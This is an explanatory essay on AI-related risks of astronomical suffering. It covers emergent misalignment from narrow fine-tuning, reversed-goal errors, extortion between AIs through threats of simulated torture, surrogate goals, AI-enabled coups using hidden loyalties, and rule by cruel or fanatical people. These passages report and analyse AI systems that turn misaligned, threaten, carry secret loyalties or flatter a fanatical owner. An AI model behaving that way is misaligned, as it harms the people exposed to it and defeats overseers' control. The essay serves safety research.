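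*Nature* published a later version by Betley, Warncke and colleagues in January 2026, titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The effect appeared in several models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and attributes it to an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. If that is right, the retrained model may have lost some of its restraint without acquiring a reversed set of values. Betley and colleagues say that many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved.

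The result means developers can't assume a small error in training will affect only the task they were training. It is weaker evidence for SignFlip. Betley's team used bad examples on purpose, and most of the answers were still acceptable, even on questions selected for the test. A model that says AI should enslave people may be imitating a villain from its training data, and the experiment didn't test whether it would work towards that aim over a long period. A superintelligence might also learn so differently that the finding wouldn't apply to it.

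### Keeping AI away from the worst outcomes

The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), proposed a way to guard against reversals. A hyperexistential risk, in his terms, is an AI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wants designers to keep every AI so unlike such a system that no simple mistake could turn one into the other. An AI that maximises a complete measure of human values fails this test, because one reversed sign would make it minimise them. (The same measure would also tell a hostile AI exactly what to threaten.)

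Yudkowsky first considers giving the AI a decoy, by telling it that the worst possible event is for a particular meaningless code to appear on a piece of paper. If torture scores −100 and the paper −1,000, an AI whose goals were reversed would cover the universe with paper and leave people alone, or at worst kill them as an ordinary paperclip maximizer would. But an AI that was working properly would realise that the paper was a danger only because its own goals mentioned it, and so would have a reason to leave the decoy out when it built a successor. To fix this, he suggests choosing a harmless event that would probably happen at least once anyway, and scoring it so that it is worth only a little effort to prevent.

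His preferred solution is to build the first powerful AIs without a full representation of human values. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid effects that its operators hadn't approved. If people had to label outcomes for it, they would label both death and fates worse than death as "bad". A reversal could still be fatal, but the AI's goals wouldn't contain the information needed to rank torture as worse than death. In OpenAI's accident, by contrast, the instructions had singled out one kind of text as especially bad.

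The drawback is that these AIs couldn't have the goal of learning everything people value, which is how some researchers hope to achieve full alignment. Yudkowsky's rule is also hard to apply to language models, because they learn in detail from human writing what people fear. A model can know about torture without having goals that refer to it, but experiments by Betley's team suggest that training can change how a model uses what it knows in ways its developers didn't intend.

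Sotala and Gloor proposed research on fallback goals, which are simpler goals that an AI would switch to if its ambitious main goal failed certain safety checks. They argue that it should be much easier to design an AI that avoids causing vast suffering than one that creates the best possible future. But people with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the AI would have to switch goals at the right time. A check that relied on the AI's own measure of happiness, for example, would miss an error in that measure. A fallback goal of reducing suffering could also attract threats from other AIs, and a sign error could turn it into a goal of increasing suffering. A goal such as shutting down safely would carry less of either risk.

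Choosing different moral values for the AI wouldn't remove every danger. Tomasik points out that classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree on the worst possible future, so SignFlip would be equally bad with either set of values. An AI that valued only happiness would be safer if its goal were reversed, because it would only prevent happiness. But a negative utilitarian AI would be safer from the errors in MisconfiguredMinds, because it wouldn't try to fill the universe with minds as the happiness-only AI would.

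### Does alignment work reduce suffering?

A small model shows what would have to be true for alignment work to increase expected suffering. Let a be the chance that developers manage to aim an AI at human values at all, and, for simplicity, also the chance that they then get the details right. An indifferent AI has probability 1 − a, and a near miss has probability a(1 − a). If the indifferent AI causes 1 unit of suffering, the average near miss causes k units and a fully aligned AI causes none, then

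E = (1 − a) + k × a(1 − a)

| Chance of success at each step (a) | Expected suffering if k = 1 | Expected suffering if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If near misses are no worse on average than an indifferent AI, all progress reduces expected suffering. If they are ten times worse, early progress triples it, and developers have to reach 90% before it falls back to its starting level. Nobody knows the values of a or k. The model also assumes that full alignment brings no suffering, though a future that followed human wishes would probably contain some.

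Gloor thinks most near misses would cause about as much suffering as an AI with random goals. Tomasik adds that some might cause less. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough about human values to avoid creating minds in the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to avoid simulating predators eating animals alive. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create far fewer sentient minds than humans would want.

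These replies concern typical near misses, but k is an average. If nine near misses in ten were as bad as an indifferent AI and the tenth was 90 times as bad, k would be 9.9. For this reason, Tomasik thinks that SignFlip and more realistic errors like it, even if very unlikely, might make near misses the most dangerous group, though he has no firm opinion.

People who keep control of an AI can correct their mistakes. OpenAI's researchers discovered the reversed reward as soon as training ended. In June 2025, other researchers at the company reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to realign a model with emergent misalignment. Such repairs depend on people noticing the problem and on the AI letting them fix it. A superintelligence would surely work out what its makers had meant, but as Tomasik says, it might not care. People would also be slow to correct an AI that ignored the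 same minds they did.

Successful alignment would also prevent much of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause. Gloor expects an AI that cared about suffering to run fewer or less detailed simulations, and to accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happier. As a singleton, it could also stop others from causing suffering. The more suffering an indifferent AI would cause, the greater the benefit of alignment, and the less a few bad near misses would matter by comparison.

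Gloor therefore thinks alignment work is probably positive even for people whose main concern is preventing suffering, but with high variance, because it makes both very good outcomes and some of the worst ones more likely. He rates it as roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. He favours corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, and AI that does what a human overseer would approve of after thinking for a very long time. He also suggests starting with an AI of limited impact that could prevent arms races and give people time to work out the rest. Gloor expects many alignment researchers to choose cautious methods like these anyway, unless they believe they have very little time.

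## A future of conflict between powerful AIs

A rival can extort an AI that cares about suffering by threatening to cause suffering unless the AI meets its demands, a threat that wouldn't work on an indifferent AI. The rival needn't enjoy cruelty, and it would stop once the plan no longer worked, but until then it would be trying to produce suffering. An indifferent AI would have no reason to add pain that didn't help with its work, whereas an extorter would design minds to suffer as much as possible per unit of computing.

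Extortion by threatening to cause suffering requires at least one powerful agent that cares about suffering, which could be a fully aligned AI, a nearly aligned one or a human government. Two AIs that were both indifferent to suffering would gain nothing by threatening each other with it, though each might threaten something else the other valued. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that if an AI had inferred its goals from human preferences, another AI might threaten the most effective violations of those preferences, such as killing people. The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that several risks in which agents cause suffering on purpose are among the largest s-risks in expectation, but nobody has data that could check this judgement.

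### When a threat pays

Suppose one AI, the target, cares about suffering and controls a star system. A second AI, the extorter, wants the system and doesn't care who suffers. It threatens to create and torture a great many simulated people unless the target hands the system over. In this invented example, the system is worth 10 units to each AI. The torture would use 2 units of the extorter's computing, and the target would find it as bad as losing 50 units. Each cell below gives the target's result first and the extorter's second.

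| | Extorter means it | Extorter is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −10, +10 | −10, +10 |
| Target refuses | −50, −2 | 0, 0 |

Once the target has refused, the extorter would lose 2 units and gain nothing by torturing anyone. An extorter that waited until then to decide would back down, and a target that knew this would refuse. To make the threat work, the extorter has to commit itself in advance, for example by building a subordinate AI that automatically starts the torture if the target refuses. If the target can see that the subordinate exists, it gives in, because it would lose 50 units by refusing and only 10 by giving in.

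The target can do the same by visibly committing to refuse every threat before the extorter has done anything. The extorter can then only lose 2 by going ahead, so it leaves the target alone. Whoever commits first has the advantage, so both have a reason to hurry. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, the torture goes ahead, and both do worse than if nobody had made a threat.

Uncertainty can lead to the same result without any race. Let q be the extorter's estimate of the chance that the target will give in, and p the target's estimate of the chance that the threat is serious. A serious threat is worth making if 10q − 2(1 − q) is above zero, which requires q to be above about 17%. Refusing is better than giving in if 50p is less than 10, which requires p to be below 20%. If the extorter puts q at 30%, it expects to gain 1.6 units and commits. If the target puts p at 15%,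 it expects to lose 7.5 units by refusing and 10 by giving in, so it refuses. The extorter then tortures its simulated people, although both AIs calculated correctly from what they believed.

The cheaper it is to cause suffering, the worse the odds an extorter can accept. If the torture cost 0.1 units instead of 2, a threat would pay whenever the target had more than about a 1% chance of giving in. Stronger compassion makes the target easier to extort as well. A target that minded ten times as much would refuse only if it thought the chance of a real threat was below 2%. (In practice it would also have to consider the next extorter, since giving in once invites more threats.)

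A successful threat causes no suffering, except perhaps a little that the extorter inflicts to prove it can carry out the threat. How much suffering extortion adds therefore depends on how often threats fail and whether extorters then carry them out.

### Why capable AIs might not reach a deal

Both AIs in the game would prefer no torture, and almost any two AIs facing a ruinous war would prefer to avoid it. This is the main reason to doubt that clever agents would fight. The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out the conditions under which research could prevent conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, meaning AIs with broadly human capabilities or better). In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why rational agents would ever choose an outcome when they all prefer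 another available one. His answer builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work on human wars.

One cause is private information. A country may attack because it wrongly expects its opponent to give up quickly. If both sides knew exactly how strong and determined the other was, they could settle on terms that reflected the likely result of a war. But each has a reason to hide its weaknesses, and proving its strength might reveal a secret weapon. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are especially likely between AIs and humans, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works.

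Agents may also be unable to commit to peace. Clifton raised this in 2020 in the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI. A state that expects a rival to overtake it may attack while it is still stronger, because the rival can't credibly promise to honour today's terms once it has the upper hand. This can happen even if both sides know everything relevant and can divide the prize however they like. A different problem arises when they can't divide the prize. Two countries could draw lots for a holy site, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to.

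The remaining cause is incompatible commitments. Suppose two AIs want to divide a galaxy. One built 70% of the infrastructure there and thinks that entitles it to 70% of the resources. The other thinks only an equal split is fair. If each builds a successor that will fight for its share, the shares add up to 120%, so they can't both get what they demand. Commitments can also clash without a dispute about fairness. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on safe Pareto improvements, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something before either can check what the other has done.

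AIs might solve some of these problems much better than people do. They could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, and the copies could report back only what was needed for a deal. They could also jointly build a new AI whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why they might still fail. An AI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect could fall behind its rivals. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could redesign themselves. And a civilisation of AIs might be so complex that nobody could work out how willing it was to fight without running simulations that needed a lot of computing power.

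Partial progress could make things worse. In the threat game, an extorter that can't commit has no effective threat, so a technology that makes promises more credible also makes extortion possible. Inspection doesn't prevent clashing commitments if the AIs have to commit before they can inspect each other. They could add a fallback rule, such as trying a second bargaining process if their first demands are incompatible. Clifton thinks rules like this would help, though the AIs could also disagree about the second process.

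Some AIs might not see conflict as a loss. An unforgiving AI would rather punish its opponent forever than accept terms it disliked, and a spiteful one would count the opponent's losses as gains. Clifton considers the pure forms of these preferences unlikely, but milder forms would narrow the range of deals an AI would accept. Training might produce such preferences by accident. If developers keep only the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by harming its opponents, even if doing so lowers its own score somewhat.

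These arguments show that capable, rational agents can end up in conflict, but they don't show how often. Human states have all the same problems and still settle most of their disputes without war. The worry about AIs is that a single failure to settle a dispute could involve far more minds than any human war.

### Giving the extorter something harmless to threaten

In the threat game, nearly all the harm comes from one outcome, where the target refuses and the extorter carries out the torture. Baumann proposes making that outcome harmless without changing anything else. The target adopts a surrogate goal, a pointless extra goal that exists only to attract threats. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The target makes itself care as much about preventing the sphere as about preventing the torture, and lets the extorter know. If the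 extorter would also lose 2 units by making the sphere, it can threaten to do that instead, with exactly the same chance of getting the star system.

| Outcome | Target's original values, torture threat | Target's original values, sphere threat | Extorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target gives in | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| Target refuses, extorter was bluffing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, extorter meant it | −50 | 0 | −2 |

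The modified target would regard the sphere as a catastrophe worth −50, so it would give in as often as before. By its original values, though, the sphere is a harmless piece of metal. If the extorter always carried out its threats when refused and the target gave in 30% of the time, the target's average loss by those values would fall from 38 units to 3, and the extorter would still gain an average of 1.6.

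Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalize this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would have played. In their model, players hand their decisions to representatives, as people might hand theirs to AIs. By default, each player tells its representative to do as well as it can in the original game. The players can instead agree to rule out some of the options and have the representatives value the outcomes differently. In our game, the extorter's representative would give up torture, and the target's would treat the sphere as worth −50. The representatives would then face the same payoffs as before, with the options renamed.

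The guarantee of improvement assumes that the representatives play the renamed game the same way as the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) lists this as one of the usual assumptions, along with players never choosing an option that is always worse than another. Nobody has to predict who would win or agree on what a fair deal would be. But finding such improvements can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under some assumptions about how the representatives play, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

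The same approach could replace a war. Two AIs could bargain exactly as they otherwise would and, if the talks failed, simulate the war and honour the result instead of fighting. The simulation would have to leave out anyone who could suffer, or the war would still cause suffering inside the computer.

### Why the extorter might stick to torture

This depends on the extorter treating the substitute as it would have treated the original. If making the sphere cost 4 units instead of 2, an extorter that expected the target to give in 30% of the time would gain only 0.2 units on average from threatening to make it. The extorter would threaten torture instead, which would still bring in 1.6. If the sphere cost 0.5 units, the extorter would threaten to make the sphere, but it could profit from threats with as little as a 5% chance of success. The target would then face more threats and lose more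 resources.

Baumann therefore wants a surrogate that makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If the surrogate hurt extorters, they might punish the target for adopting it by attacking what the target originally cared about. The balance is hard to keep because circumstances change. For example, better mining could make platinum cheap, or other industries could use it all up. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), he models a further complication, which is that only the extorter may know how much each threat would damage its reputation or how third parties would react. Torturing might make the extorter enemies that building spheres wouldn't, and a target that doesn't know this can't make the two threats equally attractive.

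Several AIs that care about suffering would be harder to protect than one. An extorter could threaten all of them with a single act of torture, but if each AI had chosen a different surrogate, the extorter would need a separate threat for each. The AIs would have to coordinate their surrogates so that one threat against a surrogate affected every AI that a threat of torture would. The extorter could also strengthen its threat by threatening both to torture and to build the sphere. Baumann suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, such as one where the AIs consider larger spheres worse, so that an extorter who wanted a stronger threat could threaten to build a larger sphere instead of adding torture.

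The target also has to convince the extorter that its goal has changed. Once it has the new goal, though, it has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats to build the sphere. Yudkowsky's objection to his decoy also applies here, because the target may want to drop the surrogate goal when it builds a successor. Baumann thinks the target could avoid this by also caring about keeping its new goals, though he admits that nobody knows how to build in such a commitment properly.

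AIs might not adopt even a perfect surrogate goal. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk compares one danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If failed negotiations no longer led to disaster, an AI might make higher demands, and a rival that expected this could refuse to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) found conditions under which each agent would choose to join, but these include assumptions about agents' beliefs that the Center wants to examine further. Early decisions could also rule out surrogate goals. Developers might adopt a sensible-sounding rule that forbids an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

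### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers measured how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat, then tried to make it give in equally often to the surrogate one.

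Explaining the idea in the model's instructions worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, and a three-step procedure was a close second. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that contains no sign the original threat was harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

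The researchers had some trouble getting sensible baseline behaviour from the models. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The team had to add instructions to prevent this. An AI that yields to any threat would be very easy to exploit. Newer models may behave differently, since the tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper came out.

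These results show that developers can make a model treat two kinds of threat alike, at least when it can only give in or refuse. But the experiment didn't include an extorter that could choose between threats, so it couldn't test whether an extorter would switch to the harmless kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that, in its informal experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. It plans to test when models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements.

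### Would settling space lead to war?

In 2018 the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in the journal *Futures* and, more briefly, in *Nautilus* that settling space would bring conflicts nobody could resolve. As people spread to different worlds, evolution and technology would turn them into different species with their own cultures and ways of thinking. These species might struggle to communicate and even doubt whether the others were conscious. Each species would arm itself in case its neighbours attacked, and the neighbours would take this as preparation for an attack.

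On Earth, governments limit this kind of fear by punishing violence. Torres doesn't think a government could do this across space, because the distances that would make cruelty hard to police would also delay help against an attack. Even between nearby stars, help would take decades to arrive. Deterrence would also fail if a civilisation with billions of neighbours couldn't tell which of them had attacked it. Each civilisation would then have a reason to strike first. Torres concludes that every delay in settling space is desirable.

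Danaher (2018), in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, reads the argument as showing only that we can't rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He expects isolation to make war less likely, since colonies 200 light years apart would have little contact and no shared resources to fight over. Milan Ćirković adds in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018) that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage over a fleet arriving from another star, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars, a billion would still be free, and taking one of those would be far easier than fighting for a claimed one.

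Ćirković also doubts that anyone could build the weapons Torres fears. To scatter the stars of the Milky Way, an attacker would need at least as much energy as the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns contains. The process would take tens of millions of years, giving the other side plenty of time to prepare. He is less convincing when he argues that minds no longer shaped by natural selection would leave aggression behind, because one of the AIs in the threat game tortures people even though it has no aggressive instincts.

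The large amount of resources needed for interstellar war does little to prevent extortion. An extorter can torture simulated people on its own computers and transmit the evidence, without sending a fleet. The target's defences can't stop this, and unclaimed stars elsewhere don't help if the extorter wants something only the target can give, such as a promise to leave a whole region alone. But distance would slow the bargaining. If the two sides were 20 light years apart, a threat and its answer would take 40 years, and either side could commit itself to something disastrous before the other's message arrived.

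A war between AIs also might not cause much suffering. Torres's *Nautilus* article is mainly about annihilation, and a weapon that instantly destroyed the computers around a star would end any suffering inside them. The armies might be machines that feel nothing. Such a war could waste a galaxy's resources and still cause less suffering than a peace in which both sides ran huge numbers of miserable workers. But a war would cause suffering if one side hurt minds to pressure the other or learn its secrets.

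Torres's argument is about species that drift apart, but AIs might not. An AI that wanted to keep its goals could send out exact copies of itself and have them check one another for errors, so its colonies might stay united as long as the copying worked. If several AIs with different goals left Earth at about the same time, they would distrust one another from the start. A singleton would avoid that, since it would have no rivals on Earth to extort or fear. It could still meet an AI from another civilisation, and Ćirković criticises Torres for leaving extraterrestrials out. Ćirković also suggests that every realistic singleton might be morally repugnant, because it would have to suppress anyone who wanted to live differently.

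## A future controlled by cruel or fanatical people

A singleton could also be a tyranny, because people can control AI without cooperating with anyone. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would be aligned in a narrow sense, even if it gave a cruel or fanatical owner unlimited power. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) asks readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with such an AI and the technology to upload his mind and live forever, in which case nobody would be left to restrain him.

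### Cruel people in power

Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" to describe people who score very high on at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists enjoy causing pain. The traits tend to occur together, and mild versions are common. Many people enjoy seeing a politician they dislike have a small mishap, but very few would enjoy watching torture.

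There are no reliable figures for how many people would torture for pleasure if nothing stopped them. Researchers know more about psychopathy. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled studies of the general adult population and estimated its prevalence at 4.5%, or 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Most of these people never torture or kill anyone, so extreme sadists must be much rarer.

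Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people might be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, and list dictators who showed malevolent traits, from Stalin and Mao to Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. People with these traits often crave power, and anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage in a violent struggle for it. But a list of cruel dictators can't show what share of rulers are cruel. Historians may look harder for malevolent traits in leaders who did great harm, and power itself may make people crueller. Much of the research on psychopaths comes from prisons, where researchers are unlikely to meet the patient, self-controlled psychopaths who could run a country.

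Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have probably affected history more than the personalities of individual leaders, but they still think a ruler's character matters, at least in a dictatorship. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for example, broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused far less harm. The comparison is suggestive, though they also governed a country already changed by Stalin's terror.

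### Why past tyrannies ended

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus later wrote with colleagues, points out that popular protest did not bring down the most totalitarian regimes in history. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and foreign armies overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. North Korea's regime has survived since 1948. A dictator's death was especially important because it gave a successor the chance to change course, as Khrushchev did when he denounced Stalin.

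AI might help a ruler avoid death, through medical advances or by running a copy of the ruler's brain on a computer. It could also free rulers from depending on other people, by giving them machines that would not refuse orders. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, as *AI-enabled coups* notes, and those people can refuse.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. A leader could make an AI workforce loyal to nobody else. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trusted. Senior officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power until they were ready for a coup. Forethought, which published the report, considers heads of state,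 military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

The report covers what AI with superhuman skills would make possible, so it can't be used to estimate how often people would attempt it. To prevent one person from controlling every capable AI system, it proposes safeguards such as auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the best models, and having governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

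A ruler might want his values to outlast him. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could make this possible. Human successors reinterpret their founders' wishes, but digital copies could be used to correct one another's errors. Suppose a regime keeps 21 copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any century, and restores every copy to the majority version at the end of the century. If the copies fail independently, the chance that a majority will fail in the same century at any point in a trillion years is about one in three million. A hacker who changed every copy at once could still defeat this system. The paper concludes that an institution strong enough to defend itself could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

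A foreign army might still overthrow such a regime. But if defenders have a large advantage in space, as Ćirković argued, it would protect tyrants as well as peaceful settlers. North Korea's economy is only about $30 billion, but other countries leave it alone, partly because of the damage it could do to them. They also have limited motivation to intervene on behalf of strangers. People who doubted that digital minds could suffer would have even less reason to risk a war for them.

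### What a secure tyrant would want

A permanent dictatorship wouldn't necessarily cause vast suffering. Past dictators used torture partly to extract information and frighten opponents, and a dictator whose machines could detect and stop every plot would have little need for it. One who wanted only power and admiration might fill planets with monuments or contented worshippers. He would probably neglect his digital workers much as an indifferent AI would, but he would have no reason to make them suffer.

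The amount of deliberate cruelty would then depend on whether the ruler wanted suffering for its own sake. Some past rulers seem to have wanted it. Mao enjoyed watching torture, according to biographers whom Althaus and Baumann cite, and Albert Speer said that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the men who had plotted to kill him dying in agony. The torture in Nazi camps and the Soviet Gulag also often went beyond any practical purpose, though some of that cruelty came from guards who had their own motives. Machines would replace sadistic and merciful guards alike, so the treatment of prisoners would depend only on the ruler's wishes.

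A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols conquered an empire without thinking their enemies were evil, and that a large imbalance of power makes atrocities possible. A co-author replied that someone who only wants to conquer has no motive to inflict extreme suffering forever, and might be open to compromise. The two claims are compatible, because spreading power more widely would limit what any ruler could do, and the ruler's values would matter most if that failed.

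### Punishment as a motive

Sadists cause suffering because they enjoy it, whereas fanatics may do so because they think their enemies deserve it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. It estimates that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, and that fanatics caused about two-thirds of all deaths from mass violence in that period.

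These figures depend heavily on how the authors classified each event. They say they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are uncertain. The figures also count only intentional killing, which leaves out most harm from neglect. One reader of the essay pointed to Indonesia in 1965–66, where killers supported by Western governments murdered between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge. An author replied that fanatical anti-communism had driven the killing, and that liberal democracies have institutions that help them correct such failures. Other readers thought this excused liberalism too easily, since Marxists also blame their worst atrocities on leaders who betrayed Marxist principles.

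To find out how many people support endless punishment, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. They looked for people who gave all of these answers:

- If hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- The most evil people should experience unbearable pain "forever", rather than for minutes, years or any other limited time.
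- At least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the first statement was instead that participants themselves would set up a system of endless pain for those who deserve it, the range was 7% to 11% in the first group of countries and 16% to 23% in the second.

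People can endorse endless punishment in a survey without consequences. Many participants contradicted themselves from one question to the next, and the samples didn't represent their countries. Requiring several matching answers excludes some careless responses, but it can't show what anyone would do with real power. The results are best read as evidence that the idea of endless punishment appeals to more than a tiny fringe. Support for creating hell correlated only weakly (0.25) with a measure of sadism, so sadism explains little of it.

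Fanatics who want to punish people also face a limit that sadists don't, because they need someone to blame. If a fanatic condemned all 8.2 billion people alive today to 2.5 billion years of agony, the total would be about 2 × 10¹⁹ years of suffering. That is over five million times the combined length of every human life so far, but only two millionths of the suffering that the computers around one star could produce in a year. A fanatic could cause suffering on the scale of a galaxy only by copying the victims or by condemning part of a far larger future population.

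*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests this could happen through a purity spiral, in which members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and finding new enemies. During Mao's Cultural Revolution, people considered loyal one year could be condemned as traitors the next. If a civilisation of 10²⁵ minds kept condemning 1% of its members, it would always have 10²³ victims, however many it had already punished. The paper calls this scenario far-fetched.

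Religious fanatics might also try to build the hell described in their scriptures. No serious theologian is known to have proposed this, and most believers would consider it blasphemy, since Christianity and Islam both reserve that judgement for God. The concern is people who misread their religion or use it to excuse their own cruelty, and an AI so sycophantic that it makes its owner's beliefs come true.

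An AI might lead its owner towards better values if it did what its owner would want after learning more and thinking for longer. This probably wouldn't work on fanatics, who often want to become more devout and steadfast rather than better informed. A 2024 experiment offers some hope, since conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the participants had agreed to talk to a model that would argue with them, and a dictator could train his AI to agree with him.

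### Dividing space equally

Suppose nobody seizes control, and everyone alive today gets an equal share of space to use as they like. The Milky Way alone has enough stars to give each person about 12. Dividing space this way looks like a fair compromise, since people with different values wouldn't have to agree on anything else.

If one person in 10,000 spent 1% of their share on cruelty, a millionth of all resources would go to it:

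1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Both inputs are guesses. At 10²⁵ minds per star, a millionth of the galaxy's capacity is 10³⁰ mind-years a year. If all of those minds were in agony, their suffering would pass the 2017 threshold for an s-risk in less than two days, even in the strictest version of the earlier calculation, which counts an insect as much as a person. If the threshold counts only human history, a single cruel owner using 1% of the capacity of 12 stars would pass it in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

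If sadists used a millionth of all computing for torture, that could still be a small part of the total suffering. A human civilisation that used 10% of its computing for sentient minds would produce the same amount of severe suffering without any sadists if those minds spent 0.001% of their time in it. Deliberate torture might be far more intense, though, and a millionth is ten times the amount in the earlier example of an indifferent AI.

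Fanatics could add to this. Suppose 7% of people say they would create a system of endless punishment, the lowest share found in any country surveyed, and one in a thousand of them means it. If those who meant it also spent 1% of their resources on punishment, and found or created enough people to punish, they would use about 0.7 millionths of all resources, nearly as much as the sadists.

Giving all of space to one randomly chosen person would lead to the same expected amount of cruelty as dividing it equally. There would be a one in 10,000 chance of choosing someone cruel, who would then devote 1% of space to cruelty. But dictators aren't chosen at random. If the struggle for power made a cruel person a hundred times as likely to win, the expected share of space devoted to cruelty would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. An unaccountable dictator might also devote far more than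 1% to it. The case for dividing space therefore depends partly on how strongly competition for power favours cruel people, which is where the evidence is weakest.

### A minimal rule against torture

People could divide space and still agree on one restriction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes a universal ban on "deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering upon any sentient being", perhaps as part of a constitution for space. In the example above, the ban would take nothing away from 9,999 people in 10,000, and the remaining person could still use the other 99% of their share.

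Since distance would make the ban hard to enforce, the founders could require every AI that managed a share to refuse cruel orders. If this stopped 99% of the cruelty, a hundred-millionth of all resources would still go to cruelty. The resulting suffering would exceed the strictest version of the threshold in about six months, but the requirement would prevent 99 times as much suffering as it allowed.

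A ban on deliberate cruelty wouldn't protect workers or animals who suffered through neglect. Fanatics might also reject the ban because they saw it as protecting the wicked, and trying to strip them of all power regardless of the consequences could start a war. Most sadists and fanatics would have less reason to resist if accepting the ban were a condition of receiving a share, set before anyone controlled a star, but a dictator who already controlled everything would have no reason to accept it.

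## Published comparisons of these futures

Nobody has published an estimate that covers all five futures. The closest attempt is Tomasik's 2014 list of the suffering he expected from a rogue AI and from an AI inspired by human values. Most other authors have asked a different question, whether a future with humanity in it would be better or worse than extinction. They usually let happiness offset suffering, but they have to make many of the same guesses.

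### Tomasik's two lists

Tomasik calls his figures "made-up estimates" and gives them in arbitrary units. Negative numbers represent suffering that a future would cause, and positive numbers represent suffering it would prevent.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
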